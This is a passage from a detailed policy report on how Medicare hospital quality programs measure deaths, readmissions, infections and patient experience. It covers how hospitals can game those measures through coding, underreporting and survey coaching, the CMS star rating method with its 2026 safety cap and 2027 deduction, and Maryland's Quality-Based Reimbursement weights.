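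Coding had already shifted before the program began. Lindenauer, Lagu and colleagues (2012), in *Association of diagnostic coding with trends in hospitalizations and mortality*, studied a national sample of hospital stays from 2003 to 2009. Admissions for pneumonia fell by 27%, while admissions for sepsis with pneumonia as a secondary diagnosis nearly tripled. In-hospital death rates changed as follows:

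| Principal diagnosis | 2003 | 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Sepsis, with pneumonia | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Respiratory failure, with pneumonia | 25.1% | 19.2% |
| All three combined | 8.3% | 8.8% |

The death rate fell in every group but rose slightly overall. This can happen when hospitals reclassify patients. The sickest pneumonia patients are usually less ill than the average sepsis patient, so moving them to the sepsis group lowers the death rate in both groups. When Lindenauer and colleagues also adjusted for patients' other illnesses, the combined rate fell from 8.3% to 7.8%, but that adjustment relies on the hospitals' own coding too.

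The shift also made the hospitals that used the sepsis and respiratory failure codes most look better than they were, whether or not anyone there intended it. Rothberg, Pekow and colleagues (2014), in *Variation in Diagnostic Coding of Patients With Pneumonia*, calculated death rates at 329 hospitals with and without the cases given those codes. Including them changed whether 28.3% of hospitals counted as better than average, worse or neither. Among the fifth of hospitals that used the two codes most, 41% moved to a worse category and 8% to a better one. Among the fifth that used them least, 20% moved up and none moved down.

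The conference paper *Changes in Care or Changes in Coding* (2016) comes closest to testing whether payment made this worse. It used Medicare claims from 2006 to 2013 to compare hospitals in the payment programs with critical access hospitals. After the programs began, admissions with pneumonia as the principal diagnosis fell in the participating hospitals relative to the others, and admissions for sepsis or respiratory failure with pneumonia rose. Value-based purchasing and the readmissions penalty started in the same month, so the comparison can't separate their effects. These small rural hospitals are also as doubtful a control group as in Ryan's study.

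The fall in pneumonia deaths that Ryan's team found was well under half the average gain in the simulation. Recoding could therefore account for the whole fall, though this doesn't show that it did.

For readmissions, however, the evidence suggests that recoding did not produce the fall. *Changes in coding of pneumonia* (2019) tracked Medicare patients from 2008 to 2015 under a narrow definition of pneumonia and under a broad one that included certain sepsis cases. In the period just before penalties began, readmissions fell by 1.28 points a year under the broad definition and by 1.07 under the narrow one. If recoding had produced the fall, it should have been smaller under the broad definition. The result fits the simulation, in which recoding affected readmissions much less than deaths.

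CMS responded by widening the definition. Its first proposal for the readmission measure would have added more than 630,000 patients, or 65%, according to the American Hospital Association (2015), which urged CMS to wait for an outside review. The final version was narrower. According to the AAMC, the medical colleges' association, it would include patients with sepsis as the principal diagnosis if they had pneumonia on arrival, but not those with severe sepsis. It would also include patients with aspiration pneumonia, which comes from inhaling food or stomach contents.

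Hospitals could also once keep patients out of the measure by recording their illness as aspiration pneumonia. The share of pneumonia patients given this diagnosis ranged from 4% at the 10th percentile of hospitals to 26% at the 90th. *Variation in the Diagnosis of Aspiration Pneumonia* reports an adjusted death rate of 11.0% at the hospitals that used the code most and 12.0% at those that used it least. Including these patients in the measure weakened the link between use of the code and death rates.

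CMS applied the wider definition of pneumonia to the readmissions penalty in fiscal year 2017 but to the Total Performance Score only in fiscal year 2021, seven years after it began scoring pneumonia deaths. The program's statute delayed the start because the wider definition was a substantive change to the measure (Quality Reporting Center, 2021). A hospital can still remove a patient from the measure by coding severe sepsis or respiratory failure, and those patients are the most likely to die.

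The safety domain's measure of sepsis treatment slightly discourages hospitals from coding more sepsis to raise their scores. CMS picks the cases for this measure from patients with sepsis codes, so a hospital that codes more sepsis has more patients whose treatment may be checked. Clinical measures rarely limit the gaming of one another in this way, but this one checks treatment and does not count deaths.

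### Recording more illnesses

A hospital can also make its patients look sicker without moving them. If the invented hospital records more diabetes, kidney disease and other conditions, the model's expected deaths might rise from 31 to 34. With 31 actual deaths, the adjusted rate would then be 31 ÷ 34 × 15.5% = 14.1%.

The best measurements come from the readmissions penalty, which adjusts for risk in a similar way. University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* describes a study of 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. Secondary diagnoses per patient rose 39% at 3,259 hospitals subject to the penalty and 20% at 1,115 others. The researchers attributed 63% of the reported fall in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses.

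Much of that rise may have an innocent cause, a change to the billing form. In January 2011, CMS gave hospitals more spaces on it for secondary diagnoses. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* found a large, abrupt rise in measured illness then, with the biggest increase at larger hospitals. Small hospitals make up most of the comparison group in the Michigan study, so the gap between 39% and 20% could partly reflect hospital size.

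The same study found a further, modest rise linked to federal incentives for electronic records, concentrated among the conditions that the readmissions penalty covered. This looks more like a response to money than an effect of better software, which should improve the recording of every condition. The added codes improved predictions of readmission by only about 1%. Predictions should have improved more if the codes had captured important differences between patients that the old forms missed.

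None of this proves gaming, because a hospital's score rises whether it invents an illness or starts recording a real one that it used to leave out. Ryan, who also worked on the Michigan study, said that hospitals may have recorded too little before the penalty rather than too much after it. If a hospital starts recording kidney disease that its patients really have, its expected deaths become more accurate, and its old score was unfairly low. Billing trends can't show whether the new codes are true, but an auditor could check by comparing a sample of them with laboratory results and doctors' notes.

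Recoding pneumonia as sepsis is harder to classify, because the patient may really have sepsis. The score can still mislead if the measure drops these patients, who are the sickest, so widening its definition to include them suits this problem better than punishing the coders. The problem can also arise even when no hospital is trying to raise its score. In England, changes in how hospitals coded sepsis altered the expected death rate among patients with that diagnosis, according to *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports*.

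The score gives hospitals a minor reason to record more illness, on top of the higher payments Medicare makes for sicker patients. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found that from 2012 to 2016 hospitals moved patients into the highest-severity billing groups for most of the 20 best-paid types of stay. The shift was associated with at least $1.2 billion in extra payments and was most notable in heart failure, chronic lung disease and pneumonia. All three conditions also affect the readmissions penalty.

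Congress told CMS to recover $11 billion by 2017 for overpayments linked to a new billing system that began in fiscal year 2008. CMS (2015) was doing this by cutting payment rates for hospitals in general, by 0.8% in that year's rule, whether or not a hospital had coded honestly.

CMS re-estimates the risk models behind its quality scores on newer data. If every hospital records more illness, each recorded illness adds less to expected deaths, and the average hospital gains nothing. A hospital can still gain by recording more than its competitors, and one that records less than they do scores worse.

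### Exclusions for dying patients

Some patients come to the hospital to die, and counting them in death rates would penalize hospitals for respecting their wishes. CMS therefore excludes patients who were enrolled in Medicare hospice during the year before admission or on the first day of the stay. A record of palliative care, which aims at comfort and can be given alongside treatment, does not by itself exclude a patient.

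Under the first-day limit, a hospital can't keep a death off its record by moving a failing patient to hospice on the third day. But it could enroll more dying patients in hospice on the day they arrive, or work with local hospices so that fewer of them are admitted at all.

*Association of hospice utilization and publicly reported outcomes* found that in 2012 hospitals with more hospice use reported lower pneumonia death rates, even after controlling for quality of care. The difference was small: going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of hospice use was associated with a death rate at most 5% lower, or about 0.8 percentage points on a rate of 15.5%. The study can't show that any hospital used hospice to protect its score, and regulators should be cautious about discouraging hospice care to make a measure more accurate.

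Other exclusions are harder to exploit. The pneumonia measure drops patients who leave against medical advice. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0468* specifies that if a patient has several admissions in a year, only one counts, chosen at random, so the hospital can't pick the stay that went well. Medicare's private insurers have had more control over which members count toward which score, because they could merge contracts.

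### Infections that never reach the count

Hospitals can raise the score more directly through infections, because their own staff decide what to report. They send their cases to a database run by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which compares each hospital's infections with the number it predicts. These numbers are often small, so one missing case can change the result substantially. A hospital with four predicted infections and four actual ones has a ratio of 1.0, but if it fails to report one, its ratio drops to 0.75. Underreporting can help the hospital twice, because the penalty for hospital-acquired harm uses the same infection measures.

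In October 2015, CDC and CMS sent hospitals a joint reminder after staff at some of them raised concerns. CDC and CMS's *Adherence to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s (CDC’s) Infection Definitions* describes several practices:

- Staff test patients without symptoms on arrival. If a urine sample grows bacteria, the hospital can claim that an infection appearing many days later was there all along.
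- Managers discourage doctors from testing patients who do have symptoms, so that there is no result to report.
- Senior staff overrule the infection specialist who wants to report a case.

The first two can hurt patients as well as distort the count, because doctors who treat without a test result may give unnecessary or wrong antibiotics. The agencies added that they had only anecdotal reports and no evidence of a widespread problem.

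The main federal audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017), examined how CMS had checked hospitals' data for payment year 2016. CMS compared reports with medical records at 449 hospitals, 400 chosen at random and 49 targeted. To pass, a hospital's reports had to match its records at least 75% of the time, allowing for a margin of error. All but six hospitals passed.

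The infection data may be less accurate than the pass rate of almost 99% suggests. CMS chose cases for review from the hospitals' own laboratory results, so reviewers could not find infections that doctors had not tested for. CMS also checked the number of infections but not the number of days patients spent with a catheter or central line, which affects the predicted number of infections. CMS staff had identified 96 hospitals with aberrant data patterns but targeted none of them, although the rules allowed up to 200 targeted hospitals. They gave priority to 25 hospitals that had failed to report at least half of their infections in the previous year's check. Those 25 are the strongest evidence of under-reporting in the audit, although carelessness or confusion over definitions could explain some of these cases.

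The penalty was also light. The six hospitals lost 0.6% of their Medicare payments, and CMS barred them from value-based purchasing the following year. The auditors pointed out that being barred could spare a weak hospital a loss under that program.

CMS agreed to make better use of data analysis in choosing which hospitals to check, and was working with CDC to get infection data on individual patients. CDC had already changed its definition of catheter-related urinary infections to one that Federal Register (2015) describes as simpler and less subjective. Federal Register (2015) also includes a warning that some hospitals were removing catheters too early from patients with spinal cord injuries, who need them. Early removal would lower the infection count and harm the patients without anyone falsifying a report.

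CMS still checks infection reports. For fiscal year 2027, hospitals selected for a check on *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea, must list every stool sample that tested positive for its toxin. CMS's *Clostridioides Difficile Infection (CDI) Validation Template* makes it harder to hide a positive result, but the list leaves out infections that hospitals never tested for.

### Scripts and amenities

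The Inspector General's audit did not cover the patient survey because CMS had no process for validating it. Reviewers can look up laboratory results in a patient's chart, but the chart does not record whether a nurse listened to the patient.

Patients report on the HCAHPS survey how often nurses explained things in a way they could understand. A hospital could train its nurses to begin with "I want to explain this in a way you can understand", so that patients recognize the phrase on the survey. CMS forbids hospitals to influence patients' answers. But a nurse who uses that sentence and then explains a medication well has also given better care, which makes scripting difficult to measure.

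The survey scores give a rough upper limit on how much payment encouraged coaching. Papanicolas and colleagues found that after payment began, ratings rose no faster at hospitals in the program than at hospitals outside it. If hospitals responded to the money by coaching patients, the coaching either had little effect on the average score or offset the effect of worse care. Coaching that began when CMS first published the scores in 2008 would not show up in this comparison, since hospitals in both groups had reason to do it. Norton and colleagues found more improvement on four survey measures at hospitals with more to gain, but either a script or better nursing would produce that result.

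*Hospitals as Hotels* (Goldman and Romley, 2008) examined where Medicare patients with pneumonia in the Los Angeles area went for care. A one-standard-deviation increase in a hospital's amenities, such as good food and pleasant surroundings, raised demand for it by 38%, while its pneumonia death rate affected demand much less. Hospitals therefore have a commercial reason to build attractive rooms whether or not Medicare scores the patient survey.

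Attractive rooms have a limited effect on the survey because HCAHPS has no question about food or decoration. They can raise the score mainly through quietness and the overall rating. *Changes in patient satisfaction related to hospital renovation* (Siddiqui et al., 2015) followed patients' ratings when hospital units moved into a new building. Patients rated the surroundings higher, but not their doctors and nurses. The study covered only one hospital, but it suggests that patients can distinguish pleasant rooms from good nursing.

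Paying for a quieter room isn't gaming, because it really improves what the survey measures. If Medicare's money had led hospitals to compete by building better rooms, the effect would probably appear in scores for cleanliness and quietness. But Papanicolas and colleagues found that hospitals in the program fell behind the others on cleanliness.

### What a before-and-after test would need

Value-based purchasing offers no clean "before" period for testing whether clinical measures curbed gaming of the survey, because there was never a time when surveys counted toward payment and deaths did not. The first surveys that counted came from patients discharged from July 2011 onward, and CMS began counting deaths for the following year's score that same month.

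Comparing hospitals just below and just above the minimum number of cases for a clinical outcomes score might work better. Hospitals that treat too few heart attack, pneumonia and similar patients don't get that score, so their survey counts for a third of the total instead of a quarter. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so if clinical measures discourage hospitals from gaming the survey, there should be less gaming just above the minimum. But the comparison covers only small hospitals, and the survey's weight changes at the same point, so a difference could come from the clinical measures or from the weight.

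The researcher would also need a measure of gaming that doesn't depend on HCAHPS. One option is to interview a sample of patients independently and ask differently worded questions about the same events, such as whether they could name the side effects of a new drug. If a hospital's HCAHPS score rises but its patients know no more about their medicines, coaching is a likely reason.

If 80% of patients give the top answer and 300 return the survey, chance alone typically moves a hospital's score by 2.3 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 300). Detecting coaching that adds a point or two would therefore take data from hundreds of hospitals.

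Finally, the study would have to separate coaching from practices that please patients but harm them, such as leaving them in bed after surgery, because clinical measures could plausibly discourage the harmful practices but not coaching.

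## The Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating

Under equal weights, a hospital can make up for poor clinical results with good patient survey results. Hospitals could also do this without limit in Medicare's public rating, the Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating, until 2026, when CMS added a limit for hospitals with poor safety scores. CMS publishes the rating on its Care Compare website to help patients choose a hospital, but does not use it to set payments. The rating covers some hospitals that the payment program leaves out, including critical access hospitals and, since 2023, Veterans Health Administration hospitals.

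### From 52 measures to a star

CMS and the Yale team that develops the method explained it to hospitals in January 2026. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the transcript of that briefing, goes through nine steps:

1. CMS picks measures from those it already publishes. The 2026 rating has 52, and at least 100 hospitals report each one.
2. It standardizes every result, so that 0 is the national average, 1 is one standard deviation better and −1 is one standard deviation worse.
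3. It sorts the measures into five groups: mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care.
4. It averages each hospital's standardized results within a group.
5. It combines the group scores into a summary score. Timely and effective care has a weight of 12%, and each of the other groups has 22%.
6. It drops hospitals with too little data. A hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups, and one of those groups must be mortality or safety.
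7. It splits the remaining hospitals into peer groups, according to whether they have three measures in three, four or all five groups.
8. It divides the summary scores into five clusters.
9. It turns the clusters into stars and applies the safety rule.

The eighth step uses k-means clustering, which starts with five trial centers, assigns each hospital to the nearest one, moves each center to the average score of its hospitals, and repeats until no hospital changes cluster. CMS does this separately in each peer group, and the cluster with the highest scores gets five stars.

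The score a hospital needs for five stars depends on how its peers perform. A hospital can perform exactly as it did last year and still lose a star because its peers improved or because an additional measure moved it to another peer group. Hospitals can't drop a measure on which they perform poorly, since CMS generally decides what they must report.

CMS also standardizes the group scores, which keeps each group's influence on the summary score close to its published weight. If the five groups were uncorrelated, each of the four large ones would account for about 23% of the variation in summary scores, and timely care for about 7%. Patient experience therefore matters about as much as its published 22% weight implies, at least for a hospital with data in every group. In value-based purchasing, by contrast, the spending measure affected the total more than its weight suggested.

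Peer groups mostly separate large hospitals from small ones. According to CMS's briefing slides, 2,277 of the 3,203 rated hospitals are in Peer Group 5, and 78% of those have at least 100 beds, compared with 7% in Peer Group 4. The separation helps because small hospitals' averages are based on fewer results and vary more by chance, so these hospitals would be overrepresented at both ends of a single national ranking.

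### The latent variable model

CMS published the first ratings in July 2016, three months late, after a majority of the Senate had asked it to wait. Critics objected early to comparisons between hospitals that reported very different sets of measures, as Lakeland Community and the Mayo Clinic did. The longest dispute was over the fourth step. Until 2021 CMS calculated group scores with a latent variable model instead of averaging the measures. The model treats the measures in a group as imperfect signs of one hidden quality, such as safety, and estimates how closely each measure follows it. The more closely a measure moved with the others, the more it counted toward the group score.

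The model works well when the measures in a group rise and fall together, as the survey topics do. The safety measures had no strong common pattern, since a hospital with few bloodstream infections may have many complications after surgery. As a result, the model put most of the safety group's weight on one measure. In the early releases this was PSI-90, an index of complications that CMS calculates from billing records. In the ratings planned for July 2018, most of the weight shifted to complications after hip and knee replacement.

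Rush University Medical Center in Chicago had five stars and learned that it would drop to three. Its analysts traced much of the fall to the shift in the model's weights. An invented hospital shows how that can happen. Suppose it scores +1.0 on PSI-90, −1.0 on hip and knee complications, and an average of +0.3 on six infection measures:

| Weights within the safety group | PSI-90 | Hip and knee | Six infection measures together | Safety score |
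| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier release | 80% | 10% | 10% | +0.73 |
| Later release | 10% | 80% | 10% | −0.67 |
| Simple average | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% | +0.23 |

The hospital's results are the same in every row. With safety weighted at 22%, the change between releases lowers its summary score by 0.31, about two-thirds of the typical distance between a hospital and the average. A measure with 80% of the safety group's weight also has 17.6% of the weight in the whole rating, more than the combined 12% for three small groups of process measures at the time.

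CMS argued that the model set the weights within a group from the data, instead of having experts choose them, and took account of how precisely each hospital's result was known. Critics replied that correlation is a poor guide to importance, since an infection measure can matter a great deal to patients and have no relation to hip replacements. They also pointed out that a hospital could not tell in advance which improvements would count.

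CMS postponed the July 2018 release and asked for comments, but kept the model for the ratings it published in 2019 and 2020. In a December 2020 rule, it replaced the model with the simple average, starting with the 2021 ratings. The same rule merged the three small process groups into one and created the peer groups. CMS dropped a proposal to compare each hospital's readmission score only with those of hospitals with similar shares of low-income patients.

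The critics were largely right about the safety group, and CMS conceded most of their case when it eventually adopted a simple average. The drawback of the simple average is that a complication rate from a few dozen operations now counts as much as an infection rate from thousands of patient days. Each measure's weight still changes when CMS adds or retires a measure, but a hospital can work out the new weights with a calculator.

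Clustering also made the ratings unstable. The number of five-star hospitals rose from 102 in July 2016 to 337 in December 2017, largely because CMS changed how it ran the k-means clustering.

### Fifteen survey items with the same weight

For 2026 CMS added five results from a survey of patients who had outpatient surgery or procedures. They cover the facility and its staff, communication about the procedure, preparation for going home, an overall rating, and whether the patient would recommend the place. CMS also split two combined items from the inpatient survey. Patient experience is now the largest group by number of measures, with 15 of the 52, but its weight is still 22%:

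| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items in the patient experience group | 8 | 15 |
| Items that ask for a general verdict | 1 | 4 |
| Weight of the group in the rating | 22% | 22% |
| Weight of communication with nurses | 2.75% | 1.47% |

The overall rating and willingness to recommend went from an eighth of the patient experience group to more than a quarter. CMS gave no sign that it intended this change. It may be a step backwards, because in the review by King and colleagues, answers to specific questions tracked safety somewhat better than overall satisfaction did.

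The outpatient items also limit what a hospital can gain by coaching ward nurses. A script for them can affect at most ten of the 15 items, or about 15% of the rating, because outpatients, such as those having cataract surgery, meet different staff and fill in a different survey. However, a well-run surgery center can now make up for low patient ratings on the wards.

At 118 rated hospitals, the outpatient items alone completed the patient experience group, so their patient experience scores presumably reflect only outpatients. Most of these hospitals are small. Without these new items, 98 of them would have been in Peer Group 3 instead of Peer Group 4, and four would have had no rating.

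CMS now uses average scores for every survey item instead of its former star ratings for each inpatient topic. An average gives partial credit for "usually". If 70 patients in 100 answer "always", the hospital's average is 90 out of 100 when the other 30 say "usually" and 70 when they say "never". Its top-box score, which counts only the "always" answers, is 70 in both cases. The star rating therefore gives hospitals a reason to help their unhappiest patients, which the payment formula mostly does not.

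The other new measure covers deaths across the whole hospital. It makes some of the coding described earlier less useful, because a pneumonia patient who dies still counts toward it even if recorded as a sepsis case. It also uses laboratory results and vital signs from electronic records to judge how sick patients were, and these are harder to inflate than a list of diagnoses. Hospitals still have some incentive to recode, though less than before, because this is only one of several measures in its group.

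Ratings moved a good deal between the two years:

| Rating | Hospitals in 2025 | Hospitals in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One star | 233 (8%) | 204 (6%) |
| Two stars | 661 (23%) | 670 (21%) |
| Three stars | 939 (33%) | 991 (31%) |
| Four stars | 767 (27%) | 953 (30%) |
| Five stars | 291 (10%) | 385 (12%) |

Of the 2,853 hospitals with a rating in both years, 53% kept the same rating, 29% rose and 18% fell. About 5% moved by two stars or more, and two hospitals went from five stars to two. The new measures, changes in peer group and real changes in care each account for some of this movement. But hospitals rarely change much in a year, so a patient should not read much into a one-star difference.

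### The safety cap and the 2027 deduction

Before 2026, a hospital could be in the lowest quarter nationally for safety and still get five stars. CMS proposed ending this in two stages in July 2025 (CMS, 2025) and adopted the change in a final rule dated November 21 (CMS, 2025). In the 2026 rating, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can't get more than four stars. From 2027, any hospital in that quarter loses one star unless it has only one. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures.

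The deduction replaces the cap, so a five-star hospital can't fall to four stars under the cap and then to three under the deduction, as RISE Health's *CMS drops 2026 OPPS Proposed Rule* points out.

Take one invented hospital with standardized scores of +1.0 on mortality, +1.0 on readmission, +0.5 on timely care and −1.0 on safety, which puts it in roughly the worst sixth. Suppose that in its peer group five stars start at a summary score of 0.50, four at 0.10, three at −0.30 and two at −0.70. Its rating then depends on patient experience and on the rule:

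| Patient experience | Summary score | Average only | With the 2026 cap | With the 2027 deduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1.4 | 0.59 | 5 stars | 4 stars | 4 stars |
| +0.2 | 0.32 | 4 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars |
| −1.0 | 0.06 | 3 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars |

The cap lowers the hospital's rating only when its patients are very happy, while the deduction lowers it in every row. Good survey results can still make up for poor safety under either rule. Even with the deduction, patient experience moves the hospital from two stars to four. The deduction takes away a fixed amount for poor safety, which the hospital must make up elsewhere.

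The cap on hospitals with poor safety scores lowered only 15 ratings in 2026, or 0.5% of the total. About 400 hospitals would have had five stars without it, so it affected fewer than 4% of them. If safety scores were unrelated to summary scores, that share would have been closer to a quarter. The weighted average already kept most hospitals with poor safety scores out of the five-star group.

The deduction will matter much more. Using 2024 data, CMS estimated that it would lower the ratings of 459 of 2,847 hospitals, or 16%. The 2026 figures make that plausible. About 2,360 rated hospitals have at least three safety measures. A quarter of them is about 590, and some of those will already have one star and so cannot drop further.

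Neither rule applies to hospitals without enough safety data. That exempts about 840 hospitals, or 26% of those with a rating, and most are small. Only 6% of the hospitals in Peer Group 4 have three safety measures. When a hospital has no safety measures, patient experience counts for 28% of its score, so the survey has the most influence at hospitals exempt from both rules.

CMS chose a quarter as the cutoff partly because it wanted all hospitals to work on safety. The Yale team told hospitals that a fixed minimum might catch only a few extremely poor performers. The drawback is that a quarter of hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, however safe they become. CMS acknowledged that a hospital could improve and still lose a star, but said that none of the safety measures is close to the point where nearly every hospital does well. That response is reasonable for now, but it will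 become less convincing if infections keep falling.

A gate also means that a small change in a hospital's safety score near the cutoff can change its star rating. The cutoff is about −0.67 if safety scores follow a bell curve. If the invented hospital raises its safety score from −1.0 to −0.6, its summary score rises by only 0.09, but it regains its star. It might have to improve its patient experience score by 1.8 standard deviations to gain a full star that way.

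This gives hospitals a strong incentive to improve safety, and an equally strong one to underreport infections. Six of the eight safety measures are infection counts that hospitals report themselves. The other two are PSI-90 and complications after hip and knee replacement, which the briefing transcript misprints as a "kidney" measure. In the earlier example, leaving out one infection in four improved a hospital's ratio from 1.0 to 0.75. If ratios typically vary by 0.5 between hospitals and the eight measures are independent, that raises the safety score by about 0.18, enough to lift a hospital from −0.80 to −0.62 and past the cutoff. Real hospitals' scores won't fit these assumptions exactly, but a hospital near the cutoff could plausibly gain a star by not reporting one infection.

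CMS does not plan to show on Care Compare which hospitals the cap affected. Hospitals have to work out whether they were affected by comparing their summary score with the published range for each star, and researchers can identify affected hospitals with the public code and data. From 2027, patients won't be able to tell from a three-star rating whether a hospital is average at everything or good at everything except safety, and that difference probably matters more than the rating to someone choosing where to have an operation.

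CMS would normally revise the rating method in its outpatient payment rule, but the 2027 rule appears to leave the deduction unchanged. CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet on the July proposal, mentions a star rating proposal in its introduction but describes none. The same sentence appeared in the previous year's fact sheet, so it is probably a leftover. Health Policy Alternatives' *Medicare Program* (2026), a 123-page summary of the proposed rule, has no chapter on the rating. CMS released the final rule on November 4, 2026, and National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* lists no star rating change among its key developments.

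### Do more stars mean fewer deaths?

Some link between stars and deaths is guaranteed because mortality is part of the rating. If the five measure groups were uncorrelated, the correlation between the summary score and the mortality group would be about 0.48. Five-star hospitals, roughly the top 12%, would then score about 0.8 standard deviations better than average on mortality.

The payment program's thresholds suggest that heart attack death rates have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points across hospitals. Depending on how strongly the mortality measures are correlated, five-star hospitals would have 2 to 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 heart attack patients than the average hospital, which is a modest advantage. This estimate is calculated from the rating's weights, and the real difference would be larger if good hospitals tend to do well in every measure group.

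Tests on outcomes that the rating doesn't include are more informative. The star rating doesn't directly measure outcomes after major cancer surgery. In the journal *Cancer* in 2017, Deborah Kaye and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that death rates after these operations were lower at hospitals with more stars. This suggests that the rating reflects something general about a hospital. But healthier patients may also choose higher-rated hospitals, and the adjustment for illness may not fully account for this.

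Wang, Tsugawa and colleagues (2016) found that death rates rose step by step from 9.8% at hospitals with five stars for patient experience to 11.2% at one-star hospitals. Those stars come from the HCAHPS survey alone, so the study did not test the overall rating. It does bear on whether patient experience belongs in that rating, because a survey related to death rates weakens the composite's ability to identify safer hospitals less than an unrelated survey would.

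CMS has no similar rule for mortality, so a hospital in the worst quarter for deaths can still get five stars if its other scores are high enough. If the invented hospital's mortality and safety scores were swapped, its summary score would still be 0.59 and it would keep its five stars in 2027. CMS justified the safety rule partly by the principle "Do No Harm", and infections and surgical complications are harms that hospitals cause. Deaths depend more on how sick patients were on arrival, so a similar rule for mortality would penalize more hospitals for bad luck or poor risk adjustment. Still, patients in Trenaman's survey gave clinical outcomes more than twice the weight of safety, and many of them would probably be surprised that the rule covers safety but not mortality.

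### Different systems, different winners

Patients can also consult hospital ratings from outside Medicare. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four of these, from U.S. News, Healthgrades, Leapfrog and Consumer Reports. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated as a high performer, only 10% were also high performers in another. None was a high performer in all four.

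The study predates the overall star rating. Its 10% figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because some lists are much shorter than others. If one system names 100 hospitals and another names 800, at most 100 of the 800 can appear on both. But even short lists of excellent hospitals ought to overlap at the top if the systems were measuring the same thing.

Hospital rating systems mostly measure different things. U.S. News ranks hospitals largely on how they treat difficult cases in particular specialties, while Leapfrog grades them on avoiding errors and infections. A hospital can be the right place to treat a rare cancer and have an ordinary infection rate. Such disagreement is useful to patients who know what each system measures, but confusing to those who see only a badge on a hospital's website.

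Raters also disagree because they use different weights and methods. In 2019, quality researchers led by Karl Bilimoria of Northwestern University graded the raters in *NEJM Catalyst*. They gave U.S. News a B, the CMS star rating a C, Leapfrog a C-minus and Healthgrades a D-plus. These grades were matters of judgment, and the one for CMS applies to a latent variable model that CMS has since dropped.

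Year-to-year changes in the star rating give a rough idea of how much agreement to expect between two organizations' ratings. CMS uses mostly the same measures and weights each year, yet 47% of hospitals had a different rating in 2026 than in 2025. Ratings from two organizations that use different measures, weights and data years are unlikely to match more often than CMS's ratings do from one year to the next.

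## Maryland and Medicare Advantage: more weight on patient experience

CMS gives patient experience about a quarter of the score in both of its hospital composites. Two other programs have given it half or more, at least on paper. They are Maryland's hospital payment program and the star rating for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that about half of people on Medicare choose over the traditional program. If a heavier weight improves patients' experience, or harms clinical results, the effect should be easiest to find in these two programs.

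### Maryland's own hospital program

The Health Services Cost Review Commission (HSCRC), a state agency, sets the rates that all insurers pay Maryland hospitals. Because of this system, CMS exempts the state from Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, but Maryland must show every year that its results match or beat the nation's. Its substitute, Quality-Based Reimbursement, started in July 2009, three years before the national program. Maryland's program scores most measures the same way but has no spending domain, because the state controls spending through hospital budgets.

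The weights below come from HSCRC's *Final Recommendations for Updating the Quality-Based Reimbursement Program* (2017) and from the agency's later policy documents. A rate year runs from July to June and is named after the year it ends.

| Rate year | Patient experience | Clinical care | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 2018 and 2019 | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 50% | 15% | 35% |
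| 2026 and 2027 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 2028 | 38% | 31% | 31% |

Patient experience also had 50% in rate years 2020 and 2021.

The 60% overstates the weight on the patient survey, because the domain came to include other measures. In rate years 2018 and 2019, all 50% came from HCAHPS. Maryland then added emergency department waits, dropped them, and later added a measure of whether patients with conditions such as asthma and heart failure got a timely follow-up visit. When the domain reached its peak of 60%, HSCRC gave 10 points of the total score to a new measure of emergency waits and reduced the weight on top-box survey answers, so the survey's share was below 50%.

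In rate year 2028 the survey has a weight of 25%, according to HSCRC's *Maryland Rate Year 2028 Quality Based Reimbursement Program Measure Standards* (2026). It has the same weight in the national program. The other 13 points in the domain are for emergency waits and follow-up visits for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

Maryland raised the weight because its patients gave their hospitals poor ratings. CMS noted the poor ratings in its 2015 and 2016 exemption letters and, according to HSCRC, strongly favored a heavier weight. The state had good reason to respond, since losing the exemption would have put its hospitals into the national program.

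The heavier weight came with more money. Maryland puts up to 2% of inpatient revenue from all insurers at stake, while the national program adjusts only Medicare's base payments. Take a hospital with $100 million in inpatient revenue, half of it from Medicare, that raises its patient experience score by 10 points out of 100:

- Under Maryland's rules for rate year 2019, its total score rises by 5 points. A hospital scoring 0 lost 2% of its revenue and one scoring 45 broke even, so below the break-even score those 5 points were worth about $222,000 (2% × 5 ÷ 45 × $100 million).
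- In the national program, its total score rises by 2.5 points. At the slope estimated for fiscal year 2027, that is worth about $89,000.

A Maryland hospital therefore had about two and a half times as much to gain from the same improvement.

### Maryland's scores stayed behind

The first scores after Maryland began raising the weight were not encouraging. HSCRC's 2017 document compares the share of patients who gave the most positive answer in Maryland and in the country as a whole, for October 2014 to September 2015:

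| Survey topic | Maryland | Nation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rating of 9 or 10 | 65% | 72% |
| Staff responsiveness | 59% | 68% |
| Cleanliness and quietness | 61.5% | 68% |
| Communication about medicines | 60% | 65% |
| Communication with nurses | 76% | 80% |
| Communication with doctors | 79% | 82% |
| Discharge information | 86% | 87% |

Maryland was also behind on pain management and on the transition to care at home. The average gap on the eight older topics grew from 4.6 to 4.8 points in a year. It is too early to judge the 50% weight from these figures, but they provide a baseline.

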